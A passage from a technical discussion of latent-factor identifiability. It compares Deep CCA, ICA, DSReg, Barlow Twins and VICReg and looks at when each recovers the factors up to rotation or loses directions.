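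| Encoder | Linear | Autoencoder with perfect reconstruction | Recovers the factors up to rotation |
| Tests on the methods compared here | Barlow Twins and VICReg, for independence of features only | None | None |

Deep CCA is the most promising candidate for applying either ICA or DSReg after training. ICA does not need an autoencoder if another theorem already guarantees affine recovery, as Han and colleagues' theorem does for gamma factors. DSReg's theorem likewise applies to any encoder that recovers the factors up to a rotation. DSReg would probably not help on Han and colleagues' synthetic data, though, because their neural-network generators likely make every observed value depend on every factor, which gives all the factors the same footprint. Their rendered images would be a better test.

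For Barlow Twins and VICReg, missing directions are a more basic obstacle than the rotation. Losing even one direction can affect every factor. If the missing direction is an equal mixture of all the factors, no linear combination of the remaining outputs equals any single factor.
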